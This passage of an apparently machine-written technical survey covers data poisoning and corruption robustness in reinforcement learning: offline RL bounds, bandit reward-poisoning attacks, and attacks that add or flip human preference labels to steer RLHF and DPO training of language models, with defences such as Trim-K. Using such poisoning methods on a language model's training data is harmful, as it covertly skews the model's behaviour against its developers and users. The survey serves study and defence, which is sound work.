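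With enough data, the resulting policy does nearly as well as any policy the data cover, up to a permanent loss of order dH²√(κε) when the noise is moderate. This guarantee allows poisoning to do much more harm than one with a loss proportional to ε, because √ε is much larger than ε when ε is small. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* leaves open whether the smaller loss is achievable. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) shows that guarantees for learning from human comparisons weaken similarly when coverage is partial.

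### One dataset, two explanations

The pessimistic learner needs to know ε, or a close upper bound on it, to set its penalty. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under partial coverage, no method can perform well on both clean and poisoned data without this knowledge.

Their proof uses a bandit with two arms. Suppose a website has 10,000 stored records, of which 200 are for item A and 9,800 for item B. Visitors apparently clicked on A 75% of the time and on B 50% of the time. The records fit two explanations:

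| | The data are clean | The adversary changed 1% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| True click rate of A | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| True click rate of B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Genuine clicks on A | 150 | 50 |
| False clicks on A | 0 | 100 |
| Clicks on A in the dataset | 150 | 150 |
| Better item | A | B |

A learner guaranteed to find the better item in any clean dataset, given enough records, has to choose A. If the data are poisoned, it loses 0.25 per visitor, and a larger dataset with the same proportions wouldn't change that. The loss is greatest when A has only 1% of the records and all of them show a click. The adversary could then have faked all of those clicks, and A might really get none, so the learner would lose 0.5 per visitor by choosing it. Zhang and colleagues show that, for any ε up to one half, a learner whose loss approaches zero with enough clean data loses at least 0.5 with probability at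 least 1/4 in some poisoned environment.

A learner that knows ε still can't tell which explanation is true, but it can work out which mistake its guarantee permits. If the data are poisoned, the best policy is to show B, which has 98% of the records, so κ is about 1.02. A guarantee of order √(κε) then permits a loss of only about 0.10, ignoring constants, so the learner has to choose B. If the data are clean, the best policy is to show A, and κ is 50. For a learner that must allow for 1% contamination, the guarantee then permits a loss of about 0.71, so missing A is acceptable. A learner that knows the data are clean isn't permitted this loss and must choose A.

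This also explains why the learner doesn't need to know ε when it aims only for the guarantee under uniform coverage. That guarantee allows a loss of order ε/ξ. Here ξ is 0.02, so the allowed loss is about 0.5 if 1% of the data are poisoned and zero if none are. Choosing A satisfies the guarantee in both cases.

### What a live learner can do

Live interaction lets the learner collect more data where it has few records. If the operators of a live site doubted the click data for A, they could show A to half of the next 10,000 visitors. An adversary who controls 1% of the reports could then falsify at most 100 of the 5,000 about A. That would shift A's measured click rate by at most 0.02, far too little to make 0.25 look like 0.75.

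In an MDP, a learner that interacts live first has to reach the states it wants to test. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, let an adversary see each action and replace any reward or next state in a fraction ε of the episodes. They analyse natural policy gradient, a standard method that repeatedly shifts a policy towards actions with higher estimated Q-values. If the false rewards lie between 0 and 1, this method finds a policy with a loss of order √(κε) without knowing ε. If they can be arbitrarily large, a version that filters out suspicious data achieves a loss of order ε^(1/4).

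Both results assume the learner can start episodes from a distribution that covers the states and actions the best policy uses. A learner that has to find these states itself gets a much weaker guarantee, of order d²ε^(1/7), and has to know ε to achieve it. At ε = 0.01, ε^(1/7) is already 0.52, before multiplying by d².

*A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) shows that a learner can achieve regret of order √T + C over T episodes without knowing the corruption budget C. The result holds for both tabular and linear MDPs, although the algorithm for linear MDPs is not computationally efficient. It also assumes a weak adversary. Against a strong one, a live learner that doesn't know C still has to accept higher regret on uncorrupted data to withstand a larger budget.

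*Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2024) makes this trade-off explicit with a tolerance threshold. If the actual corruption, C, stays below the threshold, the regret grows with the threshold instead of with C. If C exceeds the threshold, the regret may grow in proportion to T. Ignoring other factors, a threshold of order √T keeps the regret at about the same order as without corruption.

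The factor d is not peculiar to stored data, although it appeared to be in 2021, when the best lower bound for live learners was of order Hε. Ye and colleagues have since proved that a strong adversary who corrupts transitions can force any live learner to have an expected regret of at least

(H − 2)(d − 1)C/64.

The factor d arises here as it does in linear bandits with a strong adversary.

The two settings differ in coverage. In the analysis by Ye and colleagues, the harm from corruption for a live learner depends on how complex the set of possible environments is. For an offline learner, it depends on how well the dataset covers the differences between those environments. In a linear MDP with the best possible coverage, both come to a factor of order d. If a dataset has only a tenth of that coverage, the offline factor is ten times larger, and the learner cannot reduce it.

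Liu and colleagues measured how much choosing actions at random protects a live linear-bandit learner against a weak adversary, one who must choose the corruption before seeing the learner's action. Stored data also lack this protection, because someone who alters a finished dataset already knows which actions the collector took.

### Improvements since 2023

Many practical systems estimate Q-values with neural networks, which a linear model doesn't describe. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to much broader classes of functions, including nonlinear ones. Its method fits the data by least squares but divides each record's squared error by a number that is larger when the rest of the data contain little information about that state and action. This reduces how much a false record in a thinly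 covered region affects the whole fit.

Each of these divisors depends on all the others. A live learner can calculate them one round at a time, but an offline learner has the whole dataset at once. Ye and colleagues therefore start every divisor at 1 and recalculate them all repeatedly until no divisor more than doubles in a single pass.

They measure corruption by a total ζ, which adds up how far the adversary distorts the value estimates over n episodes. In a linear MDP whose dataset explores every direction well, they prove that the permanent loss is of order dζ/n, with a matching lower bound, so it grows in proportion to the corruption rather than to its square root. This result doesn't remove the √ε under partial coverage. Their adversary also acts while the data are being collected, so a false next state changes the rest of the episode, whereas the adversary of Zhang and colleagues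 edits a finished dataset.

The learner has to know ζ to choose how much to down-weight unfamiliar records. Ye and colleagues suggest a default setting based on results for live learners. In the live setting, this default keeps the loss at the order of the uncorrupted error as long as ζ is at most of order √n. Ye and colleagues leave open how to get a guarantee for stored data when ζ is unknown.

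Another improvement applies to datasets with more features than records. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2025) assumes that only s of the d features affect rewards and transitions, and that the learner doesn't know which. Under partial coverage, its method reduces the permanent loss to order H³√(κsε), with no power of d. If 10 of 10,000 features matter, replacing d with s under the square root makes the bound about 32 times smaller.

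Pessimistic value iteration doesn't achieve this improvement because its penalty must be large enough for every state and action. The relevant features are unknown, so the penalty for each one has to allow for the worst set of features. Tran and colleagues instead use an actor-critic method, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. The policy is fixed before each evaluation starts, so only the estimate of the policy's total value from the initial state has to be pessimistic.

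The method is not yet practical because its regression has to search through sets of features. A faster regression raises the loss to order ε^(1/4), and even then no one knows how to do the pessimistic evaluation efficiently.

For linear MDPs, the bounds on the permanent loss per episode now stand as follows, up to constants and logarithms:

| Setting | Lower bound | Best guarantee | Must the learner know the amount of corruption? |
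|---|---|---|---|
| Stored data, uniform coverage, share ε replaced | dHε | dH³ε | No |
| Stored data, uniform coverage, total distortion ζ | dζ/n | dζ/n | Yes |
| Stored data, partial coverage, share ε replaced | dHε | dH²√(κε) | Yes |
| Live learning, strong adversary, corrupted transitions | dHC/T | dHC/T | Yes, or an upper limit |

The rows with ε assume rewards of at most 1 per step, while the other two assume rewards that total at most 1 per episode, so the powers of H can't be compared between the two groups. The widest gap is under partial coverage, where a December 2025 comparison by Tran and colleagues still lists the 2021 result as the best for data without sparsity.

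## Can poisoned comparisons hide which outcome people prefer?

An adversary who controls one in eleven comparison labels can hide which of two outcomes a 55% majority prefers. Developers of language models rarely have a numerical reward for a good answer, so they ask people which of two answers is better and infer the reward from the choices. An adversary can therefore falsify the choices instead of the rewards.

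### From choices to rewards

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, links choices to rewards. If two answers have rewards r(A) and r(B), a person prefers A with probability

σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

When the two rewards are equal, the probability of choosing A is 50%. It rises to 55% when A's reward is 0.2 higher and to 73% when it is 1 higher. If a share p of people choose A, the reward difference is ln(p/(1 − p)). From people's choices, we can infer only the difference between the rewards, because adding the same amount to both leaves the probability unchanged.

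Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this model in two stages. It first trains a reward model, which assigns a reward to every answer, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It then searches for a policy that earns a high reward from the reward model without moving too far from a reference policy, usually the language model before this training. A parameter β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

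Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, summarise the derivation. For a prompt s and an answer a, the policy that solves the second stage of RLHF is

π(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp(r(s, a)/β) / Z(s),

where π_ref is the reference policy and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

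r(s, a) = β ln(π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)) + β ln Z(s).

The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one answer's reward from the other's. DPO can therefore write that formula in terms of the policy and fit the policy directly to the choices.

Most theory assumes that rewards are weighted sums of d known features, or that the policy is log-linear, meaning that the logarithms of its probabilities are such sums up to a constant for each prompt. Zhou and colleagues show that under these assumptions both methods reduce to logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features.

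### Hiding a majority

Suppose 55% of people prefer A in one world and 45% do in the other, and the adversary controls 1/11 of the labels. The adversary always reports a choice of B in the first world and a choice of A in the second. The share of labels that favour A is then 10/11 × 0.55 = 0.5 in the first world and (10/11 × 0.45) + 1/11 = 0.5 in the second. The true reward difference is +0.2 in the first world and −0.2 in the second, but people appear indifferent in both, so a learner can't determine even its sign from the labels.

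By the matching condition, an adversary with contamination rate ε can hide any majority up to 1/(2(1 − ε)). Under the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a reward difference of ln(1/(1 − 2ε)):

| Share of labels the adversary controls | Largest majority it can hide | Reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.5% | 0.02 |
| 1/11 | 55% | 0.20 |
| 20% | 62.5% | 0.51 |
| 40% | 83.3% | 1.61 |

These limits apply to every algorithm, including RLHF and DPO. Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference policy gives each answer half the time. With plenty of unpoisoned labels, both methods would learn to give A 88% of the time in the first world and 12% in the second, but with the poisoned labels they stay at 50% in both worlds.

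The size of a reward difference can be even easier to hide than its sign. If 99% of people prefer A, the difference is about 4.6, and larger differences only bring the share closer to 100%. An adversary who controls one label in 101 can make a 99% majority look like any larger one, so the learner can't tell whether A is better by 4.6 or by 46. The learner needs to know this to choose between getting B for certain and a gamble between A and something worse than B.

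Privacy protection can make it easier to hide which outcome people prefer. Some data collectors flip each label at random with a known probability, so that no label reveals for certain what a person chose. If that probability is 25%, shares of 55% and 45% become 52.5% and 47.5%. An adversary who corrupts labels after the flips needs to control only 1/21 of them to hide the difference, while one who corrupts them before the flips still needs 1/11. Zhou and colleagues also find, in their analysis of RLHF and DPO, that learning is harder when corruption comes after privacy protection.

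### When the learner chooses what to compare

In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two options in each round and sees only which one a person prefers. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, study a strong adversary who sees the pair and the true label, and may flip up to C labels over T rounds. They prove that every algorithm has regret of at least order

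(d√T + dC)/m

in some environment, where regret counts the shortfall of both chosen options. Here m is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward differences into probabilities.

The corruption term arises because the adversary can hide the best option until its budget runs out, as a strong adversary can in an ordinary bandit. Whenever the learner tests that option, the adversary replaces the label with a coin toss. If the other options are all equally good, every comparison then looks like a coin toss.

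Some algorithms do worse than this limit requires. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) shows that a one-step RLHF problem can be exactly a corrupted linear bandit, and that a standard algorithm that weights all feedback equally can then have unnecessarily high regret. Di and colleagues instead give a comparison less weight when the learner has little data on its combination of features. Their algorithm matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, provided it is given C or an upper bound on C.

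For the Bradley–Terry curve, the factor 1/m is about 10 if reward differences go up to 2 and about 400 if they go up to 6, because the curve is nearly flat where almost everyone agrees. But the lower bound uses a straight line with a shallow slope, so it doesn't prove that this factor is unavoidable under the Bradley–Terry model. A second algorithm by Di and colleagues removes 1/m from the term that grows with √T, but not from the one that grows with C.

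Flipped labels may do more damage if the learner cares most about its worst outcomes. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, measure a policy by its average return in the worst share α of its runs. The learner compares each run once with a fixed reference run, and knows the transition probabilities and an upper limit C on the number of flips. Over K runs, their algorithm has regret of at most order

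(d/m)√(K/α) + dC/(mα),

up to logarithmic factors and smaller terms. If α is 5%, the first term is about 4.5 times as large as for an ordinary average, and the corruption term is 20 times as large. The reason is that an error may fall entirely on the worst 5% of runs, each of which counts 20 times as much as it would in an ordinary average. This is an upper bound, so a better algorithm might lose less.

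### Adding false comparisons

An attacker who knows how the learner trains can also steer it towards a particular policy. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) calculate how many false comparisons this takes. They assume the attacker knows the environment, the training method and the reference policy, and can add comparisons to a clean dataset but can't change existing ones. They also assume the attacker can find two answers whose features differ by any chosen amount, which may be hard in practice. The attack succeeds if the trained policy is within a set distance of the target.

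The number of comparisons depends on how strongly each one can pull on a logistic regression. Suppose there are no clean data and the attacker adds n copies of one comparison. Let ω be the reward parameters that produce the target policy, and x the reward difference they imply between the two answers. Training also includes a penalty of (λ/2)‖ω‖², which keeps the parameters small. For training to end at ω, the pull of the comparisons must balance the penalty:

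λ‖ω‖² = n × x/(1 + e^x).

The fraction on the right is small when x is small. It is also small when x is large, because the parameters then already explain the choice well. It never exceeds about 0.278, so the attacker needs about λ‖ω‖²/0.278 comparisons, which is 15 if λ = 1 and ‖ω‖ = 2.

Clean data can raise this number considerably. With n₀ clean comparisons in a one-step problem, Nika and colleagues prove that

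(λ‖ω‖² + 2‖ω‖n₀)/0.278

false ones are enough, rounded up. With 10,000 clean comparisons, that is about 144,000 in the example. But the bound doesn't show that the attacker needs so many, because it allows for clean data that pull strongly against the target. If the clean data already lead to the target, the attacker needs none.

Nika and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of poisoned comparisons an attacker needs against DPO. If D is the distance between the parameters of the target and reference policies, and n₀ is the number of clean comparisons, the attacker needs at least about λD²/0.278 − n₀, ignoring the tolerance around the target. With λ = 1 and 10,000 clean comparisons, this bound is negative unless D exceeds about 53, so it sets no minimum for closer targets.

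From these bounds, Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes harder to attack relative to RLHF as the target moves further from the reference policy. They compare a lower bound for DPO with an upper bound for RLHF. In a one-step problem without clean data, however, the two attack sizes can be compared directly. If both methods use the same features, reward parameters of length 2 correspond to D = 2/β, which is 20 when β = 0.1. Steering DPO then takes about 1,440 comparisons instead of 15.

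This difference comes entirely from the penalty on the parameters. DPO's parameters are ten times as large as the reward model's, so the same λ penalises them 100 times as heavily. If λ were 100 times smaller for DPO, both methods would learn the same policy from the same data and be equally difficult to attack, so skipping the reward model doesn't by itself make DPO harder to steer here.

### Flipping existing labels

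An attacker who can't add comparisons may still be able to flip labels already in the dataset. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyses this attack for DPO with log-linear policies.

Training adjusts the policy's parameters until the gradient of the loss is zero. Let v be the features of the preferred answer minus those of the other answer, and x the reward difference that the current policy implies between them. The comparison contributes −βσ(−x)v to the gradient with its original label, and βσ(x)v with the label flipped. Since σ(x) and σ(−x) add to 1, flipping the label changes the gradient by βv, whatever the current policy is.

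The attacker can therefore work out the effect of every flip before training begins. If g is the gradient of the clean loss at the target policy, the attacker needs a set of flips whose changes to the gradient add up to −g. Such a set may not exist, and finding the smallest one is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case.

Yang and colleagues also give conditions that rule out an attack. No feature vector is longer than 1, so each flip changes the gradient by at most 2β, and reaching the target exactly takes at least ‖g‖/(2β) flips. The gradient g is a sum over all the comparisons, so for a fixed target this minimum typically grows in proportion to the size of the dataset.

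A sharper condition takes account of the directions of the changes. Let B be the largest change from any single flip and μ the largest absolute cosine similarity between two changes. No set of K flips can reach the target exactly if

‖g‖² > B²(K + μK(K − 1)).

With K = 100 and B = 1, the attacker can cancel a gradient of length at most 100 if μ = 1, 33 if μ = 0.1, and 10 if all the changes are at right angles to each other. The condition rules out every choice of flips, but applies only to this training method.

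In one test, Yang and colleagues used 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. They created the target by flipping seven of the labels, so they knew that a successful attack existed. Two search methods both found those seven flips. DPO trained on the altered labels produced a policy at a distance of about 0.012 from the target and 0.224 from the policy trained on clean labels. The test shows that an attacker can find such flips, but not that seven would be enough for a target chosen in advance.

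### What robust training can guarantee

A defender can calculate the same changes as the attacker. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes Trim-K, for a learner that knows the attacker has flipped at most K labels. Trim-K scores each comparison by β‖v‖, the size of the change a flip would cause, and discards the K comparisons with the highest scores. A flip doesn't alter this score, so the method works without identifying the false labels.

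With N comparisons, the average gradient stays within

(Kδ + S)/N + Kδ/(N − K)

of its clean value, where S is the sum of the K highest scores and δ is the next highest. The first term covers the honest information that Trim-K discards, and the second covers flips among the remaining comparisons. But without any defence, K flips can change the average gradient by at most S/N, which is smaller, so the formula doesn't prove that trimming helps. In experiments on three preference datasets, trimming helped most when the flips were concentrated on high-scoring comparisons. A softer version reduces the weight of those comparisons instead of removing them.

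*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* allows the adversary to alter both the recorded behaviour and the labels in a fraction ε of the comparisons. Its method fits the reward parameters to the fraction 1 − ε of comparisons that they explain best, alternating between choosing the comparisons and refitting the parameters. It then applies a robust method for learning from stored rewards.

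Discarding votes can't recover a hidden majority. If an adversary has flipped 5% of the labels comparing outcomes A and B so that the votes are tied, discarding 5% of the votes can produce a majority for A just as easily as one for B.

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the problem to n agents, such as self-driving cars that share a road. Each comparison has a separate label for every agent's preference. In a good joint policy, no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour. The loss is the Nash gap, which is the sum of what each agent could gain by such a change.

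With enough data, the guaranteed loss depends on ε and on coverage as follows, leaving out all other factors:

| Learner | What the data cover | Guaranteed loss | Value at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Every direction of the features | ε exp(√ln(1/ε)) | 0.09 |
| One agent | One good policy | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 |
| One agent | One good policy, with a further condition on its average features | √ε | 0.10 |
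| n agents | Every direction of the features | n times nearly ε | About n times the single-agent value |
| n agents | An equilibrium and every change by a single agent | n√ε | 0.10n |

The first guarantee is almost proportional to ε when ε is very small, but at 1% contamination it is hardly better than √ε. Zhou and colleagues reported gaps in the proofs of an earlier version of the single-agent paper. The table's single-agent bounds come from that paper's July 2026 revision.

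The guarantees for n agents also require far more computation, because finding a Nash equilibrium is intractable in general. Nika and colleagues therefore give a faster algorithm for a weaker goal, a coarse correlated equilibrium. In this equilibrium, the agents may coordinate through a shared random signal, and none can gain by deciding in advance to ignore it. With enough data and computation, the algorithm's guaranteed loss is also of order n√ε.

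## How does an attacker steer a learner to a policy of its choice?

An attacker steers a learner by making the learner's observations match those from an unpoisoned environment where the attacker's target policy is the best one. Any learner that does well in that environment must choose the target policy nearly all the time, and it does the same under attack because it sees the same data.

Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, state this as an equivalence. Running any bandit algorithm on rewards from a false environment is the same as running it in that environment, so its regret guarantee applies to the false rewards. Suppose the target's false average is at least g higher than any other arm's, and the learner's expected regret in the false environment is R. The learner then chooses other arms at most R/g times on average. The attacker doesn't touch the target's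 rewards, so it pays only in those rounds. If it changes each of those rewards by at most c, its expected total cost is at most

cR/g.

For a no-regret learner, R grows more slowly than the number of rounds T. The learner therefore follows the target policy in a share of rounds that approaches 100%, and the average corruption the attacker needs per round goes to zero. Steering a learner with lower regret takes less corruption.

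### A million rounds with two arms

Suppose the target arm has an average reward of 0.5 and a rival arm has an average reward of 0.8. If the rewards are clicks, the attacker can hide half the clicks on the rival, so that its average reward appears to be 0.4.

The learner uses UCB1 (for "upper confidence bound"), a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to each arm's observed average and chooses the arm with the highest total. An arm's bonus shrinks each time the learner chooses it and grows slowly otherwise, so the learner keeps returning to neglected arms. The leading term of the standard bound on how often UCB1 chooses an inferior arm is 8 ln T / g², where T is the number of rounds and g is the gap between that arm's average reward and the best arm's. For a million rounds and a false gap of 0.1, that is about 11,000 choices of the rival. The attacker changes the reward by 0.4 on average each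 time, for a total change of at most about 4,400. The learner chooses the target in the other 989,000 rounds and loses 0.3 in each, or nearly 300,000 in all.

A bigger lie costs more each time but less overall:

| Clicks on the rival that the attacker hides | Rival appears to pay | Choices of the rival, at most | Total change, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.4 | 11,050 | 4,420 |
| 5 in 8 | 0.3 | 2,760 | 1,380 |
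| 3 in 4 | 0.2 | 1,230 | 740 |
| All | 0 | 440 | 350 |

The attacker could also create a gap of 0.1 by making the target's reward appear to be 0.9, but it would then have to add 0.4 in nearly every round, for a total of almost 400,000. Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* that the total change made by any successful attack of this kind is proportional to T, because the learner chooses the target in almost every round.

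The attacker also needs to see the learner's choice first to keep the budget low. A weak adversary, which must act before seeing that choice, would use about 400,000 units of budget because it has to prepare its change in every round.

### When the attacker doesn't know the averages

If the attacker knows every arm's true average, it can subtract the right amount from each rival's reward. Guessing is risky because the attacker may subtract too little. If it subtracts only 0.2 from the rival in the example, the rival's average reward still appears to be 0.6. The learner then mostly chooses the rival, so the attacker changes the reward by 0.2 in nearly every round without steering the learner to the arm it wants.

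Jun and colleagues showed how to steer two popular algorithms without this knowledge. One is ε-greedy, which picks an arm at random with probability ε (not the contamination rate here) and otherwise picks the arm with the highest observed average. Whenever the learner tries a rival, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to put the rival's average below the target's by twice the target's margin of error. The attacker doubles the margin because the target's average may be too high now and too low later. The margin shrinks as data accumulate, so with high probability the target stays ahead until the learner next tries that rival.

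The learner then tries the other arms only when it picks at random. If the probability of a random pick in round t falls in proportion to 1/t, the learner makes about log T random picks over T rounds, and the total amount by which the attacker changes the rewards is of order log T. Jun and colleagues simulated this with two arms whose average rewards were 0.1 apart. The learner chose the worse arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack, compared with 6 rounds without the attack.

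The attack on UCB works similarly but pushes the rivals down by an extra fixed amount. In a simulation of ten million rounds, the learner chose the target in all but two rounds when attacked, compared with 156 rounds without an attack.

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) removes the need for the attacker to know which algorithm the learner uses. The attacker sees each true reward before changing it, so it can keep its own averages of the true rewards. From these it calculates an upper limit on how much better each rival is than the target, and subtracts that limit from the rival's rewards. Liu and Shroff prove that this steers any learner with logarithmic regret to the target, and that the total change to the rewards is again of order log T.

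To allow for what it doesn't know, the attacker subtracts more than necessary. With click rewards, 100 observations of each arm and a 5% allowance for failure, the formula would subtract about 0.83 from the reward of a rival arm that is only 0.3 better than the target. Actual clicks can't be changed this way, but the analysis lets rewards take any value. In the reported simulations, the general attack changed rewards by slightly more in total than the specialised one against ε-greedy, and by much more against UCB.

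### Why UCB is especially cheap to steer

An attacker who knows how long the run will last can steer UCB to a target arm by corrupting one reward from each of the other arms. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) explains that the attacker lowers an arm's first reward so far that the exploration bonus can't make up the difference before the run ends, so the learner never tries that arm again. In the paper's version of UCB, the bonus after one trial is 3σ√(ln T), where σ measures the noise in the rewards and T is the number of rounds. With σ = 0.1 and a million rounds, the bonus is about 1.1, so one false reward somewhat more than 1.1 below the target's average is enough.

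If the attacker doesn't know T, it can push a rival's apparent average further below the target's each time the learner tries that rival. After the nth trial, Zuo's attack puts that average at least 3σ × 1.1ⁿ below the target's. With high probability, the learner tries each rival at most 14 times in a million rounds and at most 18 times in a trillion. The total change to the rewards is of order σ√(log T) per rival, plus the gap between the rival's true average and the target's, ignoring even slower-growing factors. Zuo proves that no attack on UCB can succeed with a much smaller total change.

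To attack ε-greedy, an attacker must change rewards by a total of at least order log T, because the algorithm keeps trying rival arms at random, however bad they look. The attacker has to alter enough of those rewards to keep each rival's average down. Zuo suggests that UCB may be the easiest bandit algorithm to exploit, since false rewards can almost stop it from exploring.

### Rewards that follow no fixed pattern

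Some algorithms don't assume that each arm has a fixed average reward. Exp3, for example, chooses arms at random with changing probabilities and guarantees regret of order √T for every sequence of rewards between 0 and 1. This guarantee doesn't protect it from steering, because the attacker's false rewards are also such a sequence.

Ma and Zhou's attacker needs to know only how fast the learner's regret grows, or an upper limit on that rate. It reports the lowest possible reward for every action except the target and leaves the target's reward unchanged, so it doesn't have to estimate average rewards. If the target's reward is always at least ρ and the learner's regret is of order T^α, both the number of times the learner picks another action and the total change to the rewards are at most of order T^α/ρ.

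If the target sometimes gives zero reward, the attacker also has to guarantee it a minimum reward, or it won't look better than the alternatives. A higher minimum makes the learner follow the target more reliably, but the attacker may have to raise the reward in almost every round. Against Exp3, the best balance is a minimum of t^(−1/4) in round t, which is 0.1 in round 10,000 and about 0.03 in round one million. The total change to the rewards over T rounds is then of order T^(3/4).

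Ma and Zhou prove that no attack that works against every algorithm with regret of order T^α can always keep its total change to the rewards below order T^α. Their attack therefore achieves the smallest possible order when the target's reward is always at least ρ. When that reward can be zero, a gap remains between their attack's upper bound and this lower bound.

The attacks on online bandits require the following knowledge, in addition to seeing each choice and its true reward:

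| Attack | Learner | What the attacker must know | Order of total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jun and colleagues, with known averages | Any with logarithmic regret | True averages | log T |
| Jun and colleagues | ε-greedy | Algorithm, noise level | log T |
| Jun and colleagues | UCB | Algorithm, noise level | log T, or √(log T) if it knows T |
| Liu and Shroff | Any with logarithmic regret | Noise level | log T |
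| Zuo | UCB | Algorithm, noise level | √(log T) |
| Ma and Zhou, target pays at least ρ | Any no-regret learner | That such a ρ exists | T^α |
| Ma and Zhou, any target | Any no-regret learner | Regret rate α | T^((1+α)/2) |

An attacker can steer a learner even when the learner's regret is low. Suppose two sellers' products get equally many clicks on a site. One seller could make the site show only its own product, and the site would have no regret, because no other choice would have earned more clicks.

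### Why algorithms that tolerate corruption cost more to steer

If a learner guarantees low regret against any strong adversary with a budget of up to C, an attacker needs a budget above C to steer it to a much worse arm, because doing so would give the learner high regret. The guarantee requires the learner to run extra tests of arms that look inferior, and the attacker must use some of its budget to corrupt the rewards from those tests.

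Ma and Zhou measured this effect with Exp3 and ExpRb, a version of Exp3 that assumes a fixed corruption budget. In their test, the rival always paid 1 and the target 0.5, and the attacker reported every reward from the rival as 0. Each choice of the rival therefore cost it exactly 1. After a million rounds, the results were:

| Learner | Corruption budget it assumed | Rounds spent on the target | Attacker's total cost |
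|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | None | 98.5% | 14,500 |
| ExpRb | 1,000 | 98.3% | 17,300 |
| ExpRb | About 16,000 | 89.7% | 103,000 |
| ExpRb | About 251,000 | 63.2% | 368,000 |

The attack needed a budget about 25 times as large against the most cautious learner, but that learner would be just as cautious without an attacker. By the equivalence, it would also choose the rival 368,000 times if the rival really gave no reward, and would lose about 184,000 in reward, compared with about 7,000 for Exp3. A learner faces the same trade-off against any strong adversary whose budget it doesn't know.

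Lykouris and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues present algorithms that withstand corruption, but Liu and Shroff reach the opposite conclusion. They attribute the difference to the adversary, which is weak in those two papers and strong in their own.

### Steering through stored data

Many systems don't update after every reward. Liu and Shroff give the example of a news site that collects clicks during the day and updates its algorithm at night. An attacker who can alter the day's records before the update looks for the smallest change that makes the algorithm rank the attacker's target highest.

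Raising the target may then require the least change to the data. Suppose the site has 900 records of the rival, with an average of 0.8, and 100 of the target, with an average of 0.5. If the attacker minimizes the sum of the squared changes, as in Liu and Shroff's analysis, the best way to close the gap is to raise the target by 0.27 and lower the rival by 0.03, because the target's average can be moved by changing fewer records. In live steering, a similar boost would require much more change in total because the attacker would have to repeat it each time the learner chose the target.

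In Liu and Shroff's simulations with five arms and 1,000 rounds of data, every attack of this kind succeeded. They divided the size of the reward changes by the size of the original rewards, measuring each as the square root of the sum of squares. The ratio was below 10% for ε-greedy, 2% for UCB and 5% for Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible value for each arm and chooses the arm with the highest value.

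These attacks control the learner's next choice after the update. New, honest rewards could then undo the effect, unless the attacker alters them too. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) studies an attacker who can act only once, before the learner starts. The attacker adds fake records with permissible rewards to a stored log. The learner starts from this log and continues learning from genuine rewards. The fewer records the attacker has to add, the better the attack.

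An attacker can also target particular users. *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits* (Ma, Jun and colleagues, 2018) considers a learner that sees a description of each user, called the context, before it chooses an arm. The attacker alters stored rewards to make the learner choose a target arm for one context.

Other attacks leave the rewards unchanged. Yang and colleagues list earlier work in which the attacker changes the context the learner sees or replaces the action it chose. In *Learning to Attack* (2026), the attacker alters the descriptions of the options, using its own bandit algorithm to set three weights that guide the changes. The weights control how strongly to favour the target, how closely the altered descriptions must resemble normal ones, and how smoothly they must change over time.

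### Changing the best policy in an MDP

In an MDP, the target is a policy, and the attacker can change both rewards and transitions. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) treats the attack as an optimisation problem of finding the smallest change to the environment that makes the target policy better than every other policy by a chosen margin.

To steer a learner to a target policy, an attacker must make that policy outperform every other one. Rakhsha and colleagues show that the target only has to outperform the policies that differ from it in one state, because if any policy is better than the target, then changing the target's action in some single state also improves it. With ten states and five actions, this reduces the number of policies the target must be compared with from nearly ten million to 40.

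In the clickbait example, opening with A is worth 0.7 clicks in total and opening with B is worth 1.1, of which 0.5 come at the first step. To make A appear better by 0.05, an attacker must reduce the apparent value of opening with B to 0.65. Hiding nine in ten clicks on B at the first step does this by lowering B's apparent immediate value to 0.05. A already gets more clicks than B at that step, but the attacker must also offset the later clicks that B makes possible.

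If the attacker doesn't change the rewards of the target's own actions, the smallest sufficient reduction for any other action a in state s is

max(0, Q(s, a) − V(s) + m/μ),

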